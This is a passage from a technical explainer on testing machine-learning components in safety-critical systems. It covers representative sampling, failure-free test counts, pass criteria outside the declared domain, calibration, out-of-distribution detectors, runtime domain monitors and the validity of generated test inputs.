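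The two physical constraints therefore make different assumptions about the same aircraft. The altitude bound assumes it can switch at once to the fastest possible closing rate, while the diverging rule assumes it can't change direction. Stefani and colleagues describe their reduction as conservative, removing only cells that are provably infeasible or non-critical. The altitude bound fits that description, given its rate limits, but the diverging rule fits it only if the declaration also forbids changes of direction, which the system's own advice can cause.

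That last possibility matters most for testing. The right advice in a diverging encounter is usually to carry on. A faulty network that tells a descending pilot to climb would create the danger, and a test set without diverging encounters could not reveal the fault. A tester who accepts the altitude bound but doubts the diverging rule should go back to the 152,832 cells.

### Sampling in proportion to real use

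Even full coverage would not show how often the model fails in service. Wiesbrock (2026) explains why in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, using the example of a model that tells cats from dogs. The model recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and a customer in Germany wants 90% of all pictures classified correctly. Two testers each choose 1,000 pictures.

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Measured accuracy |
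|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Tester 2 | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| In proportion to the animals in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

One tester would accept the model and the other would reject it, though both marked the answers correctly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the figure the customer cares about is 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%. A *representative test set* contains each kind of input in the same proportion as real use.

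Both testers could still correct their results by weighting the two accuracies by 3/7 and 4/7, but they would lose precision. Tester 1 has only 100 pictures of dogs, and these account for most of the uncertainty in the weighted result. Its 95% interval is about ±3.1 percentage points, compared with ±1.8 for a representative set of 1,000 pictures. About 335 representative pictures would have been as informative as Tester 1's thousand.

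For a larger domain, Wiesbrock starts from an *ontology*, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties. Each combination of properties forms a class, much like a cell, and he assigns each class the probability of meeting it in use. He calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology. If a third of German dogs are black (a made-up figure), the class "black dog" has a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7, and about one test picture in seven should show a black dog.

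Nobody could write down a probability for every combination of track, signal and weather that a driverless train might meet. Wiesbrock therefore specifies how often each property occurs by itself and describes the dependencies between properties as functions. For example, summer days are warmer, and lightning often comes with storms. An algorithm then completes the joint distribution. Treating dependent properties as independent gives the wrong frequency to the classes in which they occur together, and those classes may be the dangerous ones.

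His rule is to keep splitting classes until every test in a class is about equally likely to fail. For example, black and yellow dogs can share a class if the model recognises them equally well. He concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends dividing as finely as is practical.

Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tried the idea on a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians in photographs. Its developers had reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. A test set that spread its pictures evenly over the combinations of attributes gave a clearly different figure. A test set that matched the frequency of each attribute came much closer, and one that also included the dependencies between attributes came closer still. All these pictures came from the training data, so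 the experiment shows that the method can reproduce a developer's score, but not how the network would perform on a real street.

### How many tests without a failure

Suppose a requirement says that the model must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If each test fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A model that only just misses the requirement has *p* = 0.001. The tester wants such a model to have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

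0.999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs has just under a 5% chance of passing 2,995 independent, randomly drawn tests. A worse model would be even less likely to pass them all, so passing every test supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 tests. The tester has to choose between the two plans beforehand, because extending the run after seeing a failure weakens the guarantee.

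The clean-run plan can reject a model that meets the requirement. A model that fails once in 2,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of tests needed to limit the risks of both rejecting a good model and accepting a bad one. For a model expected to fail at half the permitted rate, the formula gives about 31,500 tests if the risk of rejecting it and the risk of accepting a model at the permitted limit are each set at 5%.

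These numbers assume that the tests are independent random draws from the conditions of real use. They depend heavily on each condition appearing as often in the tests as it does in real use. Suppose a camera system fails only when the sun is low, where it misses 30% of people, and that 1% of its real pictures have a low sun. Its true failure rate is 0.3%, three times the limit. A representative set of 2,995 pictures would almost certainly reveal the problem, since the chance of seeing no failures is about 1 in 8,000. If only 0.1% of the tester's pictures have a low sun, that chance rises to 41%, and the calculation in the test report would be the same as for a representative set with no failures.

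Even with correct frequencies, the overall failure rate can hide poor performance on one group, as the average over 42 languages could. Wiesbrock imagines a system that may miss a person on the railway tracks in at most 1 in 100 million cases. It misses people with dark skin at twice that rate, but people with light skin far less often. He argues that the tester must demonstrate the failure rate for each group separately. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, each group needs its own 2,995 failure-free tests. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, that would require nearly 300,000 draws from the whole population, so sampling within the group takes far fewer tests.

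### Every cell or the likely ones

Stefani and colleagues want a test in every remaining cell, and they would leave one out for being improbable only if the certification authority agreed. EASA's guidance also asks for completeness. Wiesbrock objects that test sets built from combinations have no connection with the intended use, so their pass rates are not valid statistics unless someone adds information about frequencies in that use.

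Both are right about what they measure. Sampling by likelihood estimates how often the model fails, but it is a poor way to find failures in rare cells, which are the ones a collision avoidance system exists to handle. A cell that occurs once in 100,000 cases will be absent from 97% of representative test sets of 2,995 cases. The tester would need about 300,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

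Testing every cell finds failures in unlikely places, but only if the model fails at the point tested. If it fails on a tenth of the inputs in a cell, a single test there passes nine times in ten. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this, calling coverage necessary but not sufficient. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of the 76,416 cells separately, a tester would need about 229 million failure-free tests. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) used mathematical proof instead of single test points on a vertical collision-avoidance benchmark. They proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time, and in others they listed whole regions of inputs where the network was unsafe.

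*Pairwise testing* needs fewer tests than covering every combination, because it requires only that every pair of values from two variables occur together in some test. In the full VerticalCAS grid, altitude and time have the most pairs of values, so pairwise testing needs at least 100 × 60 = 6,000 tests, compared with 55 million for every combination. However, it can miss combinations of three values. For example, a pairwise set may include close-range encounters where the intruder climbs and others where one's own aircraft climbs fast, but none where both happen.

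Data can cover most of a variable's range and still have the wrong proportions. In a companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compared logs from the same earlier experiments with the distribution they expected for each variable. The logs had data in 89.65% of the bins for relative altitude. They compared the proportions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the expected share of each bin and *Q* is the observed share. The divergence is zero when the shares agree, and they treat 0.5 or more as a failure. Relative altitude scored 1.04, because most of the logged data lay within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude while the expected distribution spread across ±2,800 feet.

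But the expected distribution was itself a guess. Stefani and colleagues used expert judgment because they lacked the operational data they would prefer to use. They acknowledge that real encounters probably do cluster at small altitude differences, so the failure is partly due to the guess. By Cramér's *V*, another measure of the same mismatch, the fit was "good", partly because *V* is less sensitive to empty bins. The chi-squared test didn't help either. With nearly two million rows, it rejected even the distribution of time to closest approach, which matched the expected one almost perfectly.

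Aviation uses both kinds of test set. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes one set of encounters drawn from a statistical model of nine months of radar data over much of the continental United States. In another set, the distances at which the aircraft would pass are spread evenly from 0 to 10,000 feet horizontally and 0 to 2,000 feet vertically. Mixing the two without recording which set each encounter came from would distort the estimated failure rate, because every test added to fill a rare cell makes that cell look more common.

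A tester who does want a single set can record the probability φ<sub>*i*</sub> of each class, measure its failure rate μ<sub>*i*</sub>, and estimate the overall rate as Σ φ<sub>*i*</sub>μ<sub>*i*</sub>. Neyman allocation, the standard rule for making this estimate as precise as possible, sets the number of tests in each class proportional to φ<sub>*i*</sub>√(μ<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − μ<sub>*i*</sub>)). Wiesbrock and Großmann print the rule without the square root, which would assign too many tests to the classes with the highest failure rates. In the cats and dogs example, the correct rule gives 551 dogs in 1,000 pictures, and their version gives 668.

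If the probabilities later turn out to be wrong, the tester can recompute the overall rate from the same tests. The list of cells in which the model failed doesn't depend on the probabilities. That is a good reason to report results cell by cell, however the tests were chosen.

### Selecting tests from a pool with unfamiliar inputs

Photographs and text don't come with a short list of variables to divide into bins. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, learn the variables from the training data. They train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. For simple drawings of 4,096 pixels, six numbers were enough. Five corresponded to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the sixth carried no information. The tester can then divide these numbers into bins and count combinations as before.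 Before counting, Dola and colleagues discard inputs that look unlike the training data, so that invalid generated images don't inflate the coverage. This filter might also discard the person curled up on the landing pad, even though the declared domain includes that case.

A different approach ranks individual inputs. When people can label only perhaps 100 inputs from a large unlabeled pool, the tester uses a *test selection metric* to choose which. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts*, compared 15 such metrics, including random selection. They used 13 models that recognize handwritten digits, steer a car from camera images, classify film reviews or detect malicious Android apps.

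There were 30 combinations of model and pool. In 17 of them, half the pool was out-of-distribution: corrupted inputs, inputs altered to mislead the model, data from later years, data from another source, or data with different proportions of the classes. Each metric selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs. Five metrics work only for classification, which leaves 1,640 experiments in all. These are averages over the 22 classification settings and the four budgets, whose mean is 125 inputs:

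| Selection metric | Model errors found | Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DSA (distance-based surprise adequacy) | 105 | 73.07 |
| DeepGini | 59 | 35.87 |
| Random selection | 16 | 1.97 |

DSA prioritizes inputs whose internal response in the network is closer to that of training examples from another class than to that of examples from the predicted class. DeepGini prioritizes inputs on which the model is least certain. The model misclassified about 84% of the inputs DSA selected, which makes DSA's test sets useless for estimating accuracy. Random selection estimated accuracy best but found few errors.

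Four of the metrics were designed to estimate accuracy, but none of them beat random selection on classification. The estimate from one of them, DeepEST, was off by 22.68 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it chose too many inputs the model gets wrong. The ranking of the metrics changed little from one kind of shift to another, so a tester doesn't need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar data the pool contains.

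Tests can reveal many errors but few distinct faults. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar errors into clusters and checked that retraining on one cluster mostly repaired that cluster. On film reviews with their simplest model, DSA found 123 errors in 2 clusters, while random selection found 21 errors in 4 clusters. DAT, a metric that picks uncertain inputs from the familiar data and random ones from the unfamiliar data, found about 35 errors in 7.5 clusters on average. In this experiment, DAT would have been more useful than DSA to a tester looking for different kinds of failure, even though DSA found the most errors.

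Even a random sample estimates accuracy only for the pool it comes from. One digit reader in the study got 98.68% of the ordinary test digits right, but only 50.06% in a pool where half the digits had been altered to mislead it, which implies that it recognised hardly any of the altered ones. If 1 digit in 20 were altered in real use, its accuracy would be about 94%. The half-and-half mixture was chosen for the experiment, so a tester who builds such a pool should report accuracy on each half separately, and combine the two figures only by weighting them with a measured frequency of altered digits in real use.

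## Deciding what counts as passing outside the declared domain

A *pass criterion* is the rule for deciding whether the model's behaviour on a test input is acceptable. Inside the declared domain, the criterion follows from the requirement. For example, the landing-pad camera must find a given share of the people on the pad. That requirement doesn't apply outside the domain, so the tester has to choose another criterion.

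### Setting the criterion before the test

Suppose a tester flies the landing-pad camera at dusk without first setting a pass mark, and the detector finds 72% of the people. If the tester then decides that 70% is enough, the test could never have failed. Choosing among several measures after seeing the results also makes a pass more likely. If a poor model has a 20% chance of passing each of four independent criteria by luck, it has a 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup> = 59% chance of passing at least one.

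Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, write each criterion as a description of the inputs, a measure and a threshold, and settle all three before choosing the method to test. Their criteria are for uncertainty estimates, but the form works for any test. For example, a criterion could require a model to find at least 60% of the people in daylight pictures from 50 to 80 metres. They let the threshold differ between regions of the input space.

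The criterion used inside the domain may make no sense outside it. A European sign detector can't give the right answer for a Chinese sign because its list of possible answers doesn't include it. Sometimes the right answer becomes unclear gradually. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) brightens small photographs of animals and vehicles in steps and asks whether a badly washed-out picture of a dog should still count as a dog. The consequences of an error can change too. A false detection on the landing pad normally just causes a delay, but it is dangerous if the air taxi's battery is nearly empty.

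### A correct answer, or a limited loss

A tester can reasonably demand a correct answer when one still exists and the system can neither avoid the input nor fall back on something else. For example, an air taxi passes below 20 metres on every landing, and at 15 metres there is still a correct answer to whether a person is on the pad. The tester measures performance the same way as inside the domain, by labelling the pictures and counting errors.

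A limited loss is acceptable when the system can tolerate extra errors, for instance because it processes several pictures of the same scene. The landing-pad detector processes up to 15 pictures a second, and the aircraft can hover while it does so. If the detector found a person in only half the pictures and its misses were independent, it would miss that person in five consecutive pictures only 3% of the time. But it may well miss someone curled up on the ground in all five, so the tester should count missed people per landing rather than per picture.

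The limit also needs to specify how the loss of performance is measured. Guérin and colleagues' classifier was right on 93.7% of the original pictures, and on 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. At factor 2, the model passes if the criterion allows accuracy to fall by up to 15 percentage points, but fails if the criterion allows the error rate to at most double, because the error rate rises from 6.3% to 19.6%.

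### Declining to answer or handing over

A model can decline to answer if someone or something else can do the task. Sicking and colleagues give the example of a medical system that must not outline the structures in a CT scan unless it is 99.5% certain. The tester measures the error rate among the answers the model gives and the share of inputs it declines. Both need limits, because a model that declines every input would meet a limit on the error rate alone.

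Another of their examples is a factory where a model inspects products and passes doubtful ones to a human inspector. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 products must leave the factory with a defect. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 products are defective and the model wrongly approves 50 of those. At most nine defective products can leave the factory, so the model's uncertainty estimate has to flag at least 41 of the 50 for the inspector, assuming that the inspector misses nothing. Flagging a random 82% of the approved products would catch the same number on average, so the estimate is useful only if it catches them by flagging far fewer products.

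A hand-over also takes time. Suppose an air taxi descends at 2 metres per second and leaves its detector's domain at a height of 20 metres, ten seconds before touchdown. If the alert takes one second and the pilot needs six to understand the situation, three seconds remain to stop the landing. The tester should therefore time the whole sequence with real pilots who aren't expecting the alert.

### Reaching a safe state

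When no correct answer is available and nobody can take over in time, the only remaining requirement is that the system do no harm. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a self-parking car that must not collide with a pedestrian "unless its velocity is zero". This requirement applies to the whole car, so the tester has to run the whole car, in simulation or on a track, and count the runs that violate it.

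If the car travels at 30 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in about 10 metres. If snow halves the deceleration, the car needs nearly 16 metres and is still moving at about 21 km/h after 10. An emergency brake set to act 10 metres from a pedestrian would therefore pass on a dry surface and fail on snow, even if the detector worked perfectly in both cases.

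The car's emergency brake acts when the object detector identifies an obstacle within a critical distance, so it does nothing if the detector misses the pedestrian. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose a confidence score that combines the model's uncertainty with measured conditions such as fog, light and speed. A car could slow down when that score is low, even if the detector reports no pedestrian. The tester should include runs with the detector switched off to check that the safe state doesn't depend on the component under test.

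One system may need all four demands. These criteria for the landing-pad camera are illustrations:

| Condition | Demand | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 m, daylight | Still correct | Finds at least 87% of people, the rate measured inside the domain |
| 50 to 80 m, daylight | Worse within a limit | Finds at least 60% of people |
| Dusk | Declines or hands over | Wrongly reports a clear pad in at most 1% of pictures with people in them |
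| Lens covered | Reaches a safe state | Aircraft stops descending within 2 seconds in every run |

### Testing without a known right answer

Labels are expensive, and for some tasks nobody knows the exact answer. *Metamorphic testing* checks whether the outputs for two related inputs have the expected relation, so it doesn't need the correct answer for either input. If a tester rotates a picture of the landing pad by 90°, the box around each person should rotate with it. Adding light rain to a picture of a straight road should barely change the predicted steering angle.

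If a change *T* leaves the right answer the same, the model *f* should satisfy *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). The measure is the share *v* of pairs (*x*, *T*(*x*)) that violate this relation. In each violating pair, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

If the tester knows the accuracy on the original inputs, they can also use *v*, without any new labels, to bound how far accuracy has fallen. The model is right on a changed input whenever it was right on the original and gave the same answer again, so its accuracy on the changed inputs is at least the original accuracy minus *v*. For example, if a classifier is right on 93.7% of a set of pictures and changes its answer on 10% of them after brightening, it is still right on at least 83.7%. Conversely, Guérin and colleagues' classifier fell from 93.7% to 55.2% at brightness factor 3, so it must have changed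 its answer on at least 38.5% of the pictures.

Relations can also be inequalities. Sicking and colleagues suggest that a detector's uncertainty should rise as more of a pedestrian is hidden and change quickly when the scene does. A filter that smooths the uncertainty estimates over time could violate the second relation when a car enters a tunnel.

A model that is wrong in the same way on the original and the changed input still passes. For example, a detector that never reports a person satisfies the rotation relation. A relation can also stop holding when the change is too large, since no detector should find a person in a picture darkened to complete black. The tester therefore has to state the range of changes over which the right answer stays the same, and check some of the changed inputs by eye.

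### Why uncertainty needs a wider domain

A model that can decline to answer needs its uncertainty estimate mostly where its predictions are poor. Sicking and colleagues therefore propose giving the estimate its own declared domain, usually wider than that of the predictions. The landing-pad detector's predictions have to be good from 20 to 50 metres, but the aircraft may fly at up to 100. To warn of unreliable predictions at 80 metres, the detector's confidence has to be accurate there, even though the predictions don't have to be.

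In the zone between the two boundaries, the main thing to test is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The tester has to measure calibration separately in the zone. Suppose a test set has 900 pictures from inside the prediction domain, of which the model gets 95% right, and 100 from the zone, of which it gets 45% right, so its overall accuracy is 90%. An estimator that reports 90% confidence for every picture looks perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but it is 45 percentage points too confident in the zone.

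Sicking and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to noise in the data from uncertainty due to a lack of training data. In the zone, they would focus on uncertainty due to a lack of training data, because it should grow there. They warn that recalibrating a finished model may improve its uncertainty estimates inside the training distribution without improving them outside it.

Their tests start with averages over data that differ from the training data, such as real pictures for a model trained in simulation, or street scenes with sheep and aeroplanes added. They then look for the worst individual cases and vary one property at a time. For the landing-pad camera, a tester could raise the height from 50 to 100 metres in steps and plot accuracy beside average confidence. If accuracy falls while confidence stays level, the confidence estimator fails the test, and the plot shows the height at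 which confidence stops warning of errors. Nobody has tested the confidence above 100 metres, so the system needs a separate check on height.

### How to score a detector of unfamiliar inputs

An *OOD detector* gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and flags inputs whose score is above a threshold. Many detectors compute the score from the model's internal response to the input or from the uncertainty of its output.

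The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen outside input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen inside one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one, so papers also report FPR@95, an error rate at a fixed threshold.

FPR@95 has two meanings. It can be the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outside inputs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses it for the share of outside images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of inside ones. The two can differ greatly. Suppose half the outside inputs are unmistakable and the other half look exactly like inside ones. To catch 95% of outside inputs, the detector must flag 90% of the lookalikes, and therefore 90% of inside inputs, so its FPR@95 is 90% by the first definition.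 By the second it is 47.5%, because a detector that accepts 95% of inside inputs also accepts 95% of the lookalikes, which are half the outside inputs. Its AUROC is 75%.

Results depend heavily on how closely the outside data resemble the inside data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 100.00% for telling handwritten digits from small colour photographs. When the inside data are ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the same method scores 96.74% on pictures of textures and 84.16% on NINCO, whose objects resemble the ImageNet classes more closely.

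Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. They found 655 images that show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. At the threshold that accepts 95% of images that do belong to the classes, every combination of model and detector they tried also accepted at least 51% of these outside images. The lowest rate for conventional classifiers was 64.4%.

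Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why such cases are hard. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector based on its internal features could flag dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The classifier was never trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

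Published scores can also be too high when developers test a detector on the same outside dataset they used to fit it. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) reports that, on new images from that dataset, one detector averaged 98.91% AUROC with ImageNet as the inside data and 94.51% with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. On an outside dataset not used for fitting, its averages fell to 91.65% and 74.70%, because it had largely learned to recognise particular datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the inside data, a simple score fitted without outside data reached 80.84%, so fitting on outside data had made the detector worse at recognising new kinds of outside input. Testers should therefore include at least one source of outside data that the detector's developers never used.

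### When outside inputs are rare

Suppose 1% of inputs are outside the domain, and a detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the rest. In 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 outside ones and 495 of the 9,900 inside ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, are right. If π is the share of outside inputs, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*dπ* / (*dπ* + *a*(1 − *π*)).

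If half the inputs in a test set were outside the domain, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AUROC doesn't depend on π, so it doesn't reflect this difference. With a detection rate of 49%, roughly the best result on Rozumnyi and colleagues' images, only 9% of alarms would be correct in use.

At 95% detection, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half the alarms to be right. Even a 1% rate might be too high for video, because at 15 frames a second it produces nine false alarms a minute, compared with 45 at a 5% rate. Waiting for several flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm helps only if the false alarms don't come in runs. Testing whole batches of data is a separate method.

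The absence of an alarm is more informative. Of the 9,410 inputs the detector doesn't flag, only five are outside the domain, about 1 in 1,900. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing the requirement as a maximum false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The requirement should also include the expected share of outside inputs, so readers can work out how many alarms the operator will have to handle.

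### A domain monitor in flight

A *monitor* is a component that checks inputs during operation and signals when an operating assumption seems to be violated. Torens and colleagues tested one in twelve drone flights at Cochstedt, Germany, in October 2022.

One part of their monitor compares height, speed, camera angle and position with fixed limits. Satellite navigation gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the software subtracts the elevation of the terrain to get height above the ground. The other part compares the brightness, colour saturation, contrast and amount of edges in each picture with those of the training pictures. To measure edges, it applies a filter that highlights sharp changes in brightness, then calculates the share of pixels above a set value. A switch treats the detector's output as trustworthy only if both parts find nothing wrong.

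The camera recorded 6,993 pictures, and six of the twelve flights broke a declared limit on height, speed or camera angle. The detector scored much better on pictures within the limits, which supports the choice of limits but doesn't show that an aircraft with the monitor would find more people. A mannequin in a discarded picture no longer counts as missed, even though the detector hasn't provided a usable detection of it.

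When the monitor discards a picture, safety depends on the fallback. In the team's design, a warning light comes on, a counter shows how many pictures the monitor has discarded in the last 30 seconds, and the pilot judges the live picture. The flights didn't test whether this works, and the monitor had no connection to the autopilot.

Of the four picture measures, only the amount of edges revealed the blur from the tape over the lens. It was at most 0.01 in the blurred pictures and at least 0.1 on the other flights, so any threshold between those values would have caught every blurred picture without a false alarm. But that threshold would be chosen after seeing the data, and the data cover only one kind of blur over one airfield. Fresh snow on the pad might also produce few edges. A proper test would be to fix the threshold, at 0.03 for instance, and then fly again over different ground.

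### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking errors

The landing-pad detector missed 13% of the mannequins even inside its declared limits, where a monitor of those limits should raise no alarm. Guérin and colleagues raise this as a general objection to OOD detection, which rejects unfamiliar pictures even when the model gets them right and accepts familiar ones even when it gets them wrong. They would judge a monitor by whether it rejects the model's wrong answers. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard for inputs both in and out of distribution.

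To test the objection, Guérin and colleagues used the known origin of every picture to simulate a perfect OOD detector. They paired each of three inside datasets with nine outside sets and ran two networks on all of them. When the outside pictures showed new classes of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases. It did worse when the outside pictures were blurred, brightened or altered to mislead the model, and it also rejected many correct answers.

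Their brightness figures show how this happens. The classifier gets 63 of every 1,000 original pictures wrong, and 196 of every 1,000 at brightness factor 2. With 1,000 of each, a perfect OOD detector rejects all the bright pictures, which catches 76% of the errors but also discards 804 correct answers. If only 1% of the pictures in use are that bright, it catches 3% of the errors, because nearly all the errors are then on ordinary pictures.

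The choice of standard also changes which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, one called Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious when judged by the model's errors, but not when judged by unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues criticise uncertainty-based detectors for flagging ambiguous pictures from inside the distribution. By the standard of errors, flagging them is often right, since the model may well be wrong about them. Such a detector fails by either standard when the model makes a confident mistake, such as calling a dog a cat.

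Domain monitors are still necessary, although the objection is right about errors. Testers can score a monitor on errors only where they have labels, and they have none for conditions that nobody anticipated. Hodge and colleagues agree that an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily unsafe, but point out that the safety argument was made for the declared domain and provides no guarantee outside it. An operator therefore needs to know when the aircraft is at 80 metres, even if the detector is still correct.

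A tester can serve both purposes by recording three facts about each test input: whether it was outside the declared domain, whether the model was wrong, and whether the monitor flagged it. The same run then gives the monitor's detection rates for outside inputs and for errors. A monitor that flags nearly all outside inputs but few errors can enforce the declared domain, though the system needs another way to detect errors inside it.

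## Making test inputs that are meaningful and truly outside

A test outside the operating assumptions can be worthless for two reasons. The input may have no right answer, or a different one from what the tester wrote down, so a "failure" shows nothing about the model. Or the model may have trained on thousands of similar inputs, so a pass doesn't show how it handles unfamiliar ones. Avoiding one problem makes the other more likely. For example, distorting a picture more makes it less like the training data, but also makes it harder to recognise what the picture shows.

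### Inputs without a right answer

Ordinary software can reject a meaningless input, as when a square-root function raises an error for a negative number. A classifier of animal pictures has no such check, so it will label a photograph of a car as some animal. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore leave the decision to people, counting an input as valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input doesn't have to be realistic, since a digitally altered dog can look very strange and still be recognisable as a dog. The Chinese road sign is invalid for the European sign detector, except in a test of whether the detector declines to answer.

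Riccio and Tonella used three classification tasks to study five programs that generate test images. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels directly, for instance by brightening the image or adding noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the numbers inside a network that generates images. DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into curves, moves their control points and turns the result back into pixels.

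Automated validators accepted 84% of the generated images, and their verdicts matched those of 220 human assessors 78% of the time. That agreement is less impressive if most images are valid. For example, if the assessors also accepted 84% of the images, a validator that accepted every image would match them 84% of the time.

### Right answers that change

Even a valid image can have the wrong label. Like metamorphic tests, the generators rely on changes that shouldn't alter the correct answer, but Riccio and Tonella found that sometimes they do. For example, a small change can close the top of a handwritten 4 and turn it into a 9. If the model then outputs "9", the generator reports a failure because the label is still 4, even though the model is right.

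Altered inputs whose correct label has changed can make up a large share of the reported failures even when they are rare overall. Suppose a generator alters 10,000 digits and 1% of them become a different digit. The model reads those 100 correctly, but they are counted as failures because the test still uses the original labels. If the model also gets 1% of the other 9,900 wrong, there are 199 reported failures, and about half are correct answers. The list of failures becomes less reliable as the model improves. If the model gets only 0.1% of the others wrong, there are about 110 reported failures, and 91% are correct answers.

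The remedy takes little work because people need to label only the reported failures and a sample of the passes. They should label each image without seeing the original label or the model's answer. The passes matter because the generator wrongly counts an answer of "4" as a pass even when the digit has become a 9.

### How meaningless inputs inflate coverage

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) examined DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third generator, DeepConcolic. Its automated check rejected 42% of the generated tests as invalid on average, and all of them in the worst case. That average is far higher than the 16% that Riccio and Tonella's validators rejected, but the two studies have only two generators in common.

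Dola and colleagues also measured *neuron coverage*, which, unlike the coverage of cells, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a set level. They used LeNet-1, a network with 52 neurons. Among the first inputs from DeepXplore, the valid ones activated 36 neurons (69.2%), and adding the invalid ones raised the total to 42 (80.8%). With DLFuzz, the valid inputs activated 24 neurons and the invalid ones 23, so neuron coverage barely differed between the two groups.

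In ordinary software, an invalid input mostly exercises the code that checks inputs and reports errors. A neural network has no separate part for these checks, so the same neurons process meaningful and meaningless inputs. A tester who keeps adding inputs to raise neuron coverage may therefore be collecting meaningless ones.

### Filters that remove the inputs a tester needs

Testers can filter out invalid inputs automatically. Both validators in Riccio and Tonella's study use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the model's training images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the validators reject any image it rebuilds badly. Dola and colleagues put this kind of filter inside the test generator, which then searches for inputs that serve the test's purpose and resemble the training data.

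This treats "valid" as meaning "like the training data", which is reasonable for a test inside the training distribution but defeats the purpose of a test outside it. Such a filter might discard the person curled up on the landing pad, or one standing there at dusk. Riccio and Tonella observed this kind of error in the validators, which had trouble with simple images that people considered valid but that differed from the original dataset. The validators also had trouble with datasets rich in detail.

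Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Dola and colleagues choose the threshold that best separates the training data from a second dataset of different things, such as cars when the task is to classify animals. Dusk pictures might fall between the two datasets, so whether they are accepted depends on which second dataset is used. With the other validator, SelfOracle, the tester chooses what share of familiar images to reject by mistake, such as 1%, but still doesn't know how many meaningful but unfamiliar images it will reject.

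A filter is still useful for deciding which images people should check first. If it rejects 160 of 1,000 generated images, people can label those 160 and a sample of the rest, then put back any rejected images they recognise. Testers can also train the filter on broader data than the model's, such as pictures of people at all hours. Changing a physical quantity instead of pixels can avoid much of the problem. For example, lowering the sun in a simulated scene doesn't move the person, so the label stays correct until the scene is too dark for anyone to see them.

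### Checking an event that nobody has seen

People can tell by looking whether a picture shows a recognizable digit, but not whether an unprecedented hurricane is physically possible. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made such storms from real ones. A *gray swan* is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

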